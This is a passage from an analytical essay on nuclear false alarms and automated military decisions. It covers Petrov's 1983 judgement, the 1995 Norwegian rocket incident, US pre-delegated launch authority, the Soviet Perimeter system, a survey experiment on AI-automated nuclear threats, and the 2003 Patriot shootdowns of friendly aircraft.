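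Petrov's job was to judge whether the data were real and to tell his superiors at the headquarters of the warning system. They reported to the General Staff, which would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. Petrov commanded no weapons. He said in BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that no rule limited how long he could think, but that every second he spent left the leaders less time. He decided in less than five minutes, with a telephone in one hand and an intercom in the other, and reported a false alarm.

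In the BBC's article, Petrov describes telephoning headquarters to report a malfunction, so its opening statement that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors is misleading. The General Staff also knew already, because several reported launches in quick succession had set off an automatic alert. A report of one launch would normally have waited for his judgement.

Petrov gave four main reasons for his doubt:

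- There were only five missiles. Superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive, and he thought five could do little damage.
- Oko was new and, in his word, "raw". It had entered full service only the year before. Of the first 13 satellites, which the Soviet Union launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven had worked for more than 100 days.
- The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. To earn that, the signal had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure that a signal could pass them all in those conditions.
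- The ground radars showed no missiles.

The lack of radar detections was weak evidence when Petrov decided, because radars of this kind cannot detect missiles beyond the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that the Soviet radars could give up to 15 minutes' warning of an attack and that the satellites could extend this to perhaps 30, so the radars would have missed missiles from Montana for about the first 15 minutes. At the time of his decision, they would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way. Ten minutes later, an empty radar screen would have been strong evidence, but he did not think he could wait that long before reporting. He told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he knew he had been right, and that he had put the odds at 50-50.

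### The steps between a report and a launch

In the popular account, Soviet forces would almost certainly have retaliated if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Podvig disagrees. In an essay for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he praises Petrov's decision and sees no reason to doubt his story, but he argues that people wrongly assume that the Soviet Union, like the United States, was ready to launch on warning. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, sets out a longer procedure, which went roughly like this:

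1. The warning system's computers raise an alarm and grade it as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Petrov's post assesses it.
2. The command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces assess it too, though some alarms may go straight to the General Staff.
3. The General Staff's duty officer calls the political and military leaders into a conference.
4. If the leaders agree, they send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the missile forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command makes them able to.
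5. The General Staff waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
6. The leaders decide whether to order a launch.

Most importantly, the Soviet order to launch could come only after the first explosions. Podvig learned this partly from Gennady Khromov, an official who had worked with the Soviet Military Industrial Commission since the 1960s. Khromov wrote it in the margin of Podvig's book, and Podvig published the note through the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2019). The Soviet Union waited largely because of geography. It had no radars close to the United States, so its leaders could not count on having time to decide before the first warheads landed. Around 1970, planners chose to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the early 1980s they began preparing to launch while an attack was still going on, but even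 then only after the first explosions.

If this is right, a false alarm could have led at worst to a preliminary command, because clouds over Montana could not have caused the explosions in the Soviet Union that a launch required. Podvig says the threshold for that command was not prohibitively high, because it was not a launch order. The procedure allowed a reversible step on doubtful evidence, as SAC did when it started its bombers' engines, but required near-certainty for an irreversible one.

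Podvig goes too far, though, when he says it is certain that someone higher up would have recognised the alarm as false. For the first quarter of an hour, the command centres above Petrov had the same faulty satellite data and no radar evidence against it, so the same error could have misled them all. People could also have broken the rule to wait for explosions. The 2025 paper accepts that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, although this would have been extremely risky. Andropov feared a surprise attack, and less than four weeks earlier Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people.

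Even with these reservations, Podvig's version is more convincing than the one in which Petrov alone kept the alarm from leading to war. Podvig's emphasis has also changed, since the article he wrote with Forden and Postol in 2000 called the incident "all but disastrous". It is less clear whether the safeguard still exists. Since 2020 Russia's published doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch as a possible ground for using nuclear weapons. Podvig doubts that the basic procedure has changed, because the geography is still the same.

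### What rests on documents and what on memory

The American false alarms are documented in memoranda, minute-by-minute chronologies and a Senate report. Podvig writes that documentary evidence for Soviet accidents is "virtually nonexistent", and historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories.

Several sources besides Petrov support the basic fact of a serious false alarm. Yuri Votintsev, a retired general, mentioned it in his memoirs in the 1990s. A semi-official history describes a "stern conversation" afterwards between the defence minister and the system's chief designer. It dates the alarm to July 1983, but Podvig thinks this may be an error. September fits better, because the alignment that Forden and colleagues describe occurs near the equinox.

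Almost everything known about what Petrov saw and thought comes from interviews he gave years later, and the details vary. In one account he had less than five minutes. The South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world* gives him less than ten, and reports more than 30 computer checks instead of 28 or 29. He told the Washington Post that nobody punished him, but the BBC reports that he was officially reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. The London think tank Chatham House writes that he checked readings from other Oko satellites and found that they agreed with the first, which is hard to reconcile with a false alarm caused by a reflection that depended on one satellite's position. Chatham House also says that poor weather prevented a visual check, whereas Podvig writes that Petrov recognised the alarm as false after looking for visual confirmation.

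These discrepancies are modest for memories that old, and the main events are the same in each account. His stated reasons are less reliable, because he called his decision partly a guess and spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", and someone explaining a hunch years later may include arguments they only thought of afterwards.

### The rocket from Andøya

On 25 January 1995, shortly before sunrise, American and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage research rocket, a Black Brant XII, from the Norwegian island of Andøya. Norway's foreign ministry had told neighbouring countries, including Russia, about the launch in a letter dated 21 December 1994. The letter gave the launch site and the areas where parts of the rocket would fall. It said the launch would take place between 15 January and 10 February, but gave no exact time because that depended on the weather.

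The radar crew at Olenegorsk, in the Russian Arctic, never got this information. Chatham House reports one claim that Russia's foreign ministry failed to pass it to the military, and another, by US senator Pat Roberts, that the letter got lost in the mail. With the letter, the crew could have compared the track on their screens with the announced launch site and impact areas.

Andøya had launched many research rockets, but this type was larger and flew higher. Forden and colleagues explain why it resembled a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The first two stages fell away too low for the radar to detect. The burnt-out third stage then coasted into view behind the fourth, with about the same speed and spacing as a Trident's discarded first stage trailing the missile. The fourth stage flew much like a Trident on its second motor, and the rocket shed its nosecone at a similar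 height and speed to a Trident.

Although the rocket was heading away from Russia, it crossed the path that missiles from the main American silos would take to Moscow. Russian planners thought an attack might begin with a nuclear explosion high above the Earth to blind their radars, and a single missile on that course could have been the start of such an attack.

The satellites provided good evidence against this. Podvig's history shows that several of them had the American missile fields in view at the time, so they would have detected a mass launch from the silos. But they could not reliably detect launches from submarines, and Forden and colleagues suggest that this gap may explain why Russian leaders reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes before ending the alert. When a sensor detects nothing, that is evidence only about the area it covers, which limited the satellites in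 1995 just as it had limited the radars in 1983.

### Yeltsin's briefcase

President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his "black" suitcase for the first time. The suitcase, called Cheget, connects the president with military leaders and can transmit his authorisation. Yeltsin said he had contacted them instantly and tracked the rocket "from beginning to end".

Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called the 1995 alarm "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Russia was briefly poised to launch a full-scale attack. He also writes that Yeltsin's display must have shown that no massive attack was coming, which makes his first claim hard to accept.

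Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects many of the competing accounts. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert went up to the briefcase automatically and subsided within minutes, reportedly without reaching the missile crews. Vladimir Dvorkin, who directed a defence ministry research institute, saw no danger. Podvig told Russia Matters that the alarm probably got no further than the early-warning army's command centre, and he rated the danger 3 out of 10. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later.

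Several people had reasons to publicise an alarm. The war in Chechnya had made the Russian army look weak, and the newspaper *Kommersant* suggested within two days that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons. The services that ran the warning system were also trying to stop the Strategic Missile Forces from taking it over, and a dramatic success could help them.

But a motive for staging the scene is not evidence that anyone did so, and Podvig's own view has shifted. In *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, his PONARS Eurasia memo for the tenth anniversary, he wrote that the alarm seems to have gone all the way up the chain of command. Russia has never officially disclosed the details, so the question remains open. The danger depends little on whether Yeltsin opened the briefcase that morning, because there was one rocket, it was flying away from Russia, and no warhead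 had exploded. Podvig's score fits those facts much better than Pry's superlative.

### Expectations about a real attack

Petrov's belief that an American attack would be massive worked as a prior probability. He thought an attack would almost certainly involve far more than five missiles, so a report of only five was evidence against an attack.

Suppose the other evidence leads an officer to put the probability of an attack at 50%. The officer thinks that only 1% of real attacks would begin with about five missiles, but that half of all false alarms would show that many. By Bayes' rule, a report of five missiles lowers the probability of an attack to about 2%. Now suppose the screen instead shows several hundred missiles, which the officer expects in 90% of real attacks and 5% of false alarms. The probability then rises from 50% to about 95%.

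An officer who reasons this way will dismiss a real attack that starts small, and an enemy who knows this can plan such an attack. The officer will also believe a false alarm that looks massive. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches. The wait for explosions makes that less likely than he implies, but Petrov would have lost his best argument. The false attack on NORAD's screens in November 1979 did look massive.

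Someone who believed that wars never start with a few missiles would have dismissed the Norwegian rocket at once, but someone who had studied blinding attacks had reason to take a single missile seriously. Neither belief came from experience, and the 1% in the example is also a guess. Changing it to 20% would raise the probability of an attack after a report of five missiles from 2% to about 29%.

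### Reliability and doubt

Petrov also doubted the alarm because he knew Oko's faults. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, when operators have most reason to be sceptical. As engineers remove the faults, each alarm is more likely to be real, but operators also get less practice at rejecting false ones and may come to trust the system more than its improvement justifies.

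A system might give ten false alarms a year, of which its operators wrongly accept 1%, or about one every ten years. If engineers cut the false alarms to one a year, but the operators now trust the system and accept 20% of them, they will accept one about every five years, twice as often as before. If they accepted only 5%, it would happen about once in 20 years. Better equipment makes these mistakes rarer only if the share of false alarms that operators accept grows by a smaller factor than the number of false alarms shrinks.

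It is uncertain whether a more reliable Oko would have changed Petrov's decision. Chatham House thinks earlier failures affected his judgement, and notes that he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. Bruce Blair, who had met him, believed nobody had trained Petrov to accept a computer's assessment as final. Podvig points out that the satellites' designers, by contrast, took pride in having computers make the assessment. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were all professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, and he believed any of them would have passed the alarm on as real. If he was right, his education and training may have mattered as much as the reliability of the equipment.

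The number of missiles would have looked odd even on a flawless system, but Petrov suspected the top reliability rating because he knew how the equipment usually behaved. An officer who had seen only correct alarms would have had no reason to find that rating strange.

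## Nuclear launch authority given in advance

Petrov and the officers at NORAD had to recognise that the attacks their systems reported were not happening. Their governments also feared a real attack that would kill the leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before anyone could order a counterattack. An enemy who expected such an attack to succeed would have a reason to strike first.

American presidents responded by giving commanders advance authority to launch nuclear weapons, and later by planning to fire before the enemy's warheads landed. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to send the order to retaliate if its leaders were killed. These arrangements make retaliation more certain, but each could start a war by mistake in a different way.

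### A president who might not be there

Presidential control of American nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. In 1948 Harry Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb, as Knight-Boyle recounts in *All the King's Weapons* (2025). The bombs had no locks, so Truman left them with a civilian commission. The wait for a president's decision mattered little at the time because Strategic Air Command (SAC) expected to need 40 to 45 days to go to war, but by 1957 it expected to need two hours.

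By then the president could also die in the opening minutes of an attack. *Declassified Pentagon History Provides Hair-Raising Scenarios of U.S. Vulnerabilities to Nuclear Attack* (Burr, 2012) quotes a secret 1960 study that called the command system "fragile, and highly vulnerable to a surprise nuclear attack". In 1978 a Pentagon advisory board concluded that a president caught in Washington could command the forces until the warheads arrived, or try to escape, but not both. Burr wonders whether such studies exaggerated what Soviet forces could do, but presidents had to plan without knowing.

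### What Eisenhower allowed

In April 1956 Dwight Eisenhower first let commanders use nuclear weapons, under set conditions, against aircraft attacking the United States. In May 1957 he approved a wider authorisation that also covered defence against attacks from the sea and attacks on American forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. It could not take effect until the State and Defense departments agreed on detailed instructions and he approved them, which took until late 1959.

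The commanders of SAC and of the American forces in Europe and the Atlantic were among those who received the authority, according to Burr (2001), in *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960*. McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to John F. Kennedy and then to Lyndon Johnson, summarised the rules in 1964, when they were still essentially Eisenhower's. The National Security Archive describes them roughly as follows:

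| Event | What the commander could do alone | Duty to try the president first |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines about to strike the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | None |
| Major attack on American forces abroad | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory | Every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" |
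| Soviet strategic attack on the United States | SAC's commander could order an attack on Soviet territory | The same |

Eisenhower evidently set stricter conditions where a mistake would do more harm. He thought firing a nuclear weapon at a bomber far from any city was "a very much less serious matter" than bombing the Soviet Union, so he asked for less checking before it was done. The authority in the middle row was riskier than it looks, because the instructions made no general distinction between nuclear and conventional attacks on forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overwhelmed the American army in West Germany, the commander there could have used nuclear weapons first.

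The general condition was that "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. Feaver and Geers took the title of their paper on cyber defence from this phrase. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's orders, in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, the authority ended as soon as anyone could reach the president, and the commander had to ensure that nobody assumed it "through accident or misinformation".

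### Deciding what counted as an attack

The hard part was stating the condition. A draft from August 1958 defined an attack as a major assault that posed an immediate and vital threat to the United States or its main forces, and gave examples, such as a submerged submarine trying to enter a major American harbour. In his *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*, James Lay, executive secretary of the National Security Council, questioned several such passages. One let commanders assume that an unidentified attacking submarine or aircraft was Soviet or Chinese, but Lay pointed out that in a Middle Eastern war it might belong to someone else.

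Eisenhower went over the draft with his adviser Gordon Gray on 10 September 1958. According to Gray's notes, the State Department's *Memorandum for Record of Meeting Between Eisenhower and Gray*, Eisenhower emphatically rejected the submarine example. He said the navy could deal with a submarine by other means, and he compared the intrusion to American planes flying over the Caspian Sea. He seems to have meant that both sides snooped and that doing so was not an attack.

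Eisenhower also refused to accept the section on retaliation until it specified how a commander would authenticate a report of an attack. He brought up Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion, which some listeners had mistaken for news, and talked at some length about nuclear strikes ordered on false information. He insisted that a commander had to know that a nuclear attack on the continental United States had actually occurred.

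The final orders fell short of that in at least one case. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* still has large gaps where censors removed text, but the legible part required the commander to identify every possible means of communication in advance and try them. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communication was impossible.

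The probability that silence means a nuclear attack depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose an attack would cut every link with a probability of 90%, and that faults and storms cut every link on one day in 100,000. Silence is then 90,000 times as likely on a day with an attack as on a day without one. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, silence raises it to only about 8%. In a crisis, when the daily chance might be one in a thousand, silence raises it to about 99%. The rule could therefore be sound in a crisis like that of October 1962 but reckless in ordinary times. Even in a crisis, these figures would not hold if an enemy jammed or sabotaged the links, because silence would then be more likely without a nuclear attack.

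The Atlantic commander also had to warn his bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. That left some hours to discover a mistake. Missiles cannot be recalled, so the same authority became more dangerous as they replaced bombers.

### What the officials feared

John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, feared that the instructions would leak and that allies would then restrict American nuclear weapons on their soil or expel American forces. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. He worried more about who else might end up with the authority, and said that giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". But he trusted his senior commanders, and he accepted that a fast response might require more delegation.

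Secrecy unavoidably limited the deterrent value of Eisenhower's instructions, because pre-delegated authority can discourage a strike on Washington only if the enemy knows or suspects that it exists. The instructions did not become public until the early 1980s, so until then they served mainly as insurance in case deterrence failed.

In January 1961, ten days after Kennedy took office, Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". This was the main objection to giving launch authority in advance, but Kennedy left the instructions in place.

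Some evidence suggests that the limits were weaker in the field than on paper. Daniel Ellsberg, who had studied nuclear command for the Pentagon, told a news conference in 1977 about a major at Kunsan in South Korea who had 12 aircraft in 1960, each with a 1.1-megaton bomb. According to Papers Past's *Minor officers 'had N-attack authority'*, Ellsberg said the major felt he could order them to their targets in Russia and China. The account relies on Ellsberg's recollection of what the major believed, but it is plausible because a secret instruction to half a dozen commanders could not physically stop a major from giving the order.

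The most rigid orders, codenamed Furtherance, applied if the president died or disappeared during an attack. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) reports that they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, regardless of who was responsible and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with Johnson recommended changing the orders, and he changed them so that a conventional attack would bring only a conventional response.

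Later presidents withdrew more of the authority. The last formal delegation apparently ended in 1992. It had let NORAD's commander use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend North America after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually recognised that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Better warning and communications also made the authority less necessary.

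### Locks that bring the decision back

Eisenhower's limits were instructions, and a commander who disobeyed them would still have had working weapons. With a coded lock, the crew cannot use a weapon without permission, because they do not have the code until the central command sends it.

Knight-Boyle describes how this works in the United States today. The president's plastic card, often called "the nuclear codes", only proves to a command centre that the caller is the president. The centre then sends a message, reportedly about 150 characters long, that contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes for checking that the order is genuine, and codes that unlock the missiles. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers share control of 50 missiles. A launch needs the "votes" of two crews, so one rogue crew cannot launch alone, but a valid order can still be carried out if three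 crews die or refuse.

Some weapons got their locks late. Submarine crews who had lost touch with their leaders still had some technical ability to launch until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded device for the missiles on Trident submarines. Anyone who looked only at the formal rules would have overestimated the president's control.

Locks also bring back the problem that Eisenhower was trying to solve, because the surviving weapons are useless if everyone who can send the code dies. The United States deals with this by adding places that can send a valid order. One airborne command post is always ready to take off within minutes, and another type of aircraft can relay the president's order or launch land-based missiles itself if their control centres are out of action. The president or a successor with authority still has to live long enough to decide.

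### Firing before the warheads land

A leader who might not survive an attack can also decide to retaliate before it arrives. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report missiles and before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack sometimes means the same thing and sometimes means waiting for the first explosions, as the Soviet plans of the early 1980s required. The American launch-under-attack option of the late 1970s relied on electronic warning.

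Ground radars might not detect an intercontinental missile until about ten minutes into its flight, and Knight-Boyle reports estimates that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide. The launch order could go out in one minute, and land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the crews received it. A president in a hurry might therefore decide before the radars could detect anything, relying on satellites alone.

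According to the National Security Archive (2019), William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, objected to this option in the autumn of 1979 because he thought warning systems were not good enough to justify a rapid launch of the Minuteman missiles. Ronald Reagan's later directive on nuclear planning nevertheless included launch on warning as a way to keep Moscow "uncertain".

Bruce Blair objected that launch under attack weakened the demand for confirmation. In the first section's worked example, two independent alarms left the chance of a real attack at about even, and a third raised it to 99.9%. If the first two alarms come from satellites and radars and the third is a nuclear explosion, a president who launches before the explosion does so when the chance of a real attack is only about even. The true figures for American sensors are unknown and probably better, and a crisis would change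 the base rate. But an official panel had reached a similar conclusion in 1970, when it doubted that any president could be sure an attack was under way without confirmed detonations.

Defenders of the option can fairly reply that a president may always wait, and that in the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 nobody got as far as asking the president for a decision. They can add that an enemy who knows the silos may be empty has less reason to attack them. Blair's argument still seems stronger, because procedures that allow ten minutes for a decision put pressure on whoever has to make it. The benefit is also small. Launching early saves missiles that would otherwise be destroyed in their silos, but it does not protect any city, and submarines at sea can retaliate later anyway.

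The option might not have worked in a real attack. In 1981 the Joint Chiefs studied what would happen if an enemy first struck the warning and communication systems, and they rated the probability of carrying out a launch under attack as "low". A competent attacker would presumably start with those systems. A false alarm leaves them intact, so the military would have been best able to carry out the launch when there was no attack.

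### Perimeter

Soviet leaders had the same fear about their own command posts. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was their way of making sure that a strike on Moscow would not prevent retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, describe its sensors and checks, and the National Security Archive describes what its crew could do. Together the accounts give this sequence:

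1. In a crisis, the authorities activate the system. In peacetime it stays off.
2. Radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If they find one, the system checks whether it still has a communications link to the Soviet leadership.
4. If the link is dead, the system treats the leaders as dead and passes launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker.
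5. If the crew decides to act, it fires command rockets, which transmit launch orders in flight to the missiles in their silos.

The command rockets replaced the radio stations and cables that an attack would have destroyed. The crew still made the final decision, so Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but not the launch. It resembled Eisenhower's orders in this respect, except that a machine checked the conditions, which his commanders had to check themselves. Perimeter's trigger was in one way stricter than the legible rule for the Atlantic commander, which let him infer an attack from silence alone.

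Declassified texts of the American orders exist, though they are heavily redacted. Knowledge of Perimeter comes largely from interviews with former Soviet officers and defence officials. The interviews support the basic account of a semi-automatic system with a human crew, rather than the machine of rumour and of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* that would fire the whole arsenal by itself. It is less certain how long Perimeter stayed in service. The National Security Archive says it may have operated as late as the early 1990s, while Schwartz and Horowitz say it may still be active in some form. It is also unclear how free the crew would have been to refuse to launch. With explosions overhead and no word from Moscow, they might have regarded the launch as an order already given.

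### More time to wait, and another way to fail

Perimeter could make a launch on false warning less likely. A leader who believes that retaliation will follow even if he is killed has less need to hurry. In the F/(F + M) rule, such a system reduces M, the loss from holding back during a real attack. Suppose the leader assigns a loss of 100 both to a mistaken launch and to losing the power to retaliate. Without such a system, holding back during a real attack would lose that power, so he should launch if the probability of an attack exceeds 50%. If the system would still deliver the retaliation nine times out of ten, the expected loss from holding back falls to 10, and the threshold rises to 100/110, or about 91%.

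This works even if the system is secret, because it only has to reassure the leader who owns it. It could deter an enemy only if the enemy knew about it.

Perimeter could also have false alarms of its own. Sunlight on clouds could not have set it off, because it required a nuclear explosion followed by silence from the main command post. But a Soviet warhead that went off by accident near the command post would satisfy both conditions without any American attack, even if every sensor worked perfectly. A single bomb from a third country might do the same. The two checks are not independent, because one explosion in the wrong place would cause both signals.

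Activating the system only in a crisis removes most of the occasions for such an error. But it also means the system is on when people are moving warheads, an enemy may be jamming communications, and a conventional strike might hit a command post. Blair was uneasy when he learned of Perimeter because it put launch orders in the hands of a few people with so much automation. The crew might have noticed that there had been one explosion and not hundreds, but they may not have been able to learn anything more from inside the bunker.

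Perimeter therefore reduced the overall danger only if it prevented more mistaken launches on warning than it risked causing. That depends on whether Soviet leaders would have waited because of it, and nobody has shown that they would.

### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed an American equivalent in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), an article for the website War on the Rocks. They worried that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones would leave a president less time to respond, and that a first strike might cripple the command system before anyone could order retaliation. They argued that an automated system would ensure retaliation, which would deter an enemy who knew about it.

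The argument has some force, because a president with five minutes may decide badly or not at all, and the Pentagon's own studies had found for decades that its command links were fragile. But it combines two problems that need different systems. A system meant to retaliate after leaders are killed can wait for explosions, as Perimeter did, and doesn't need to be quick. To launch missiles before they are destroyed in their silos, a system has to act on sensor data before anything has exploded. That would be launch on warning without the president, and it would have no defence against a false alarm like those at NORAD.

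Schwartz and Horowitz set out the usual replies. Automated systems fail, as the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX did before the fatal crashes of 2018 and 2019. They can fail too fast for anyone to step in, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010. Hackers might break into them. A system based on machine learning would be harder to understand than fixed rules like Perimeter's, and automation bias might lead a supervising officer to accept its mistakes. Schwartz and Horowitz write that even among scholars who are fairly optimistic about AI in nuclear forces, nearly all see substantial risk in removing people from the decision.

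A simpler objection is that retaliation can be kept possible in other ways. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening the forces that would survive a first strike, which reduces the temptation to automate. Submarines, airborne command posts and a clear line of succession serve the same purpose as a dead hand, and when they fail, they tend to fail by not launching. Lowther and McGiffin would answer that this is exactly the failure an enemy hopes for. The disagreement is over whether a successful decapitation is more likely than a false trigger, and there are no data on either.

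### Would an automated threat work?

Perimeter was for retaliation, but a government might also use automation to make a threat more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed opponent is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer can be programmed to launch anyway, so a leader who hands it the decision gives up the chance to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

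Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with British respondents. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. In one version Putin himself decides whether to launch, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early warning detects a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence has confirmed the arrangement.

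They ran the experiment three times:

| Sample | Design | Estimated chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO attacks | Support for attacking anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Each person read one version | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower with automation |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Same, with milder wording | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
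| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | Each read both versions, in random order | About 39% in both | About 9 points lower with automation |

The milder wording left out the statement that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In the first sample, 20% strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia or how much they wanted to spend on defence. An earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025), shows that an automated threat raised both measures among the public compared with a vague threat that did not mention nuclear weapons.

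The politicians were less willing to fight an automated Russia, yet, oddly, they thought it no more likely to use nuclear weapons. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down. Either explanation could be right, but reading the two versions side by side may also have drawn attention to their one difference, though Schwartz and Horowitz cite research supporting such designs. The finding comes from 117 people and has a p-value of about 0.02, so it should be replicated before anyone bases policy on it.

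In the first sample of the public, automation also raised the perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO stayed out, by over 13 points. A threat gives its target a reason to comply only if complying is safer than defying. Here the perceived dangers of defying and complying rose by about the same amount, so on a strict calculation, and contrary to the theory, the automated threat gave NATO no extra reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz think fear of an accident might still push people to give way. It might equally push a government to attack the launch system, or to demand that Russia switch it off before any talks.

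A survey like this can show that automation changes first reactions to a written scenario, but not what a cabinet would do over several days, with its own intelligence and advice from allies. Most members of parliament would have no part in that decision. The scenario also told respondents that the system existed and was running, which no real government would know for certain. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that verification would be extremely hard. No state would hand over the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it, and a state that gains from the threat has a strong reason to bluff. Its leader could secretly keep control of the launch order, and nobody outside would be able to tell.

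## Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft in 2003

None of the nuclear false alarms led to an attack, but in the Iraq war of 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries twice mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. A crew decided to fire in one case, and in the other a battery apparently fired automatically after an officer gave an order meant only to prepare it.

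### How a battery identifies a target

A Patriot battery's radar tracks each object in the air, and its computer classifies the track by speed, position, flight path and electronic emissions. The battery also runs a check called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which it sends the object a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer with the right code. A friendly aircraft whose transponder is broken will not answer, and missiles never do.

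The crew can leave more or less of the work to the computer. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two settings for identifying tracks and two for firing:

| Setting | What the computer does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Displays the track | Labels it friend, unknown or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Labels the track | Monitors the labels |
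| Semi-automatic engagement | Picks out and ranks threats | Decides whether to fire |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at any target that meets set criteria | Can stop the engagement |

In semi-automatic mode, a human has to approve each engagement (a human "in the loop"), while in automatic mode the system engages unless a human intervenes (a human "on the loop"). Operators have little time in either mode. Course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) allow 20 seconds for detecting a missile launch, after which an officer still has to verify the launch, check where the missile should land and identify the target. The crew that shot down the British aircraft had about a minute to decide.

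Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, explains that the mode suited Patriot badly. Safeguard was for nuclear war, when commanders would accept almost any risk of a wrong shot, but Patriot works in lower, more crowded airspace where mistakes are easier to make.

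When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. But they used it in the 1991 Gulf War against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for a person to handle each step. By 2002, according to CSET, the Army had made automatic engagement the default in its guidance. Hawley had warned against relying on automatic engagement in an unpublished paper ten years earlier.

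### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They received no reply to their identification friend or foe (IFF) query. They fired, and the missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

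The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the RAF's Board of Inquiry found faults in both the battery and the aircraft. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software and military accidents, testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody had fixed the fault or covered it in training.

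The Tornado's transponder should still have prevented the launch. Ground crew had tested its encrypted signal, called Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. The Board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and some failures of that kind triggered no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying with a failed transponder, but the crew had no reason to follow them.

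The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. The Board concluded that their absence made the accident more likely. If the whole transponder had lost power, though, Mode 1 would probably have failed too.

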